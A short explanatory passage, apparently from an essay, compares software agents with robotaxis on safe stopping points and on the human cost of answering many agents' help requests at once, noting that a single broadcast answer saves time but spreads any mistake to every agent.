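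Stopping is often easier for a software agent than for a robotaxi, because the agent can usually save its work and wait without blocking anyone. But if it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, it blocks people the way a car stopped in an intersection does. Its developers would need to plan safe stopping points before it begins such a task.

A single event that prompts many requests for help could be a greater problem for software agents than for cars. The blackout affected one city, but copies of a single language model can work all over the world with the same tools. If an update to a popular program led 100,000 agents to ask one question each, and each answer took two minutes, people would spend more than 3,300 hours answering. Sending one answer to all the agents would save nearly all of this time, but a mistake in it would misdirect all 100,000 of them, rather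 than one car as in Austin.
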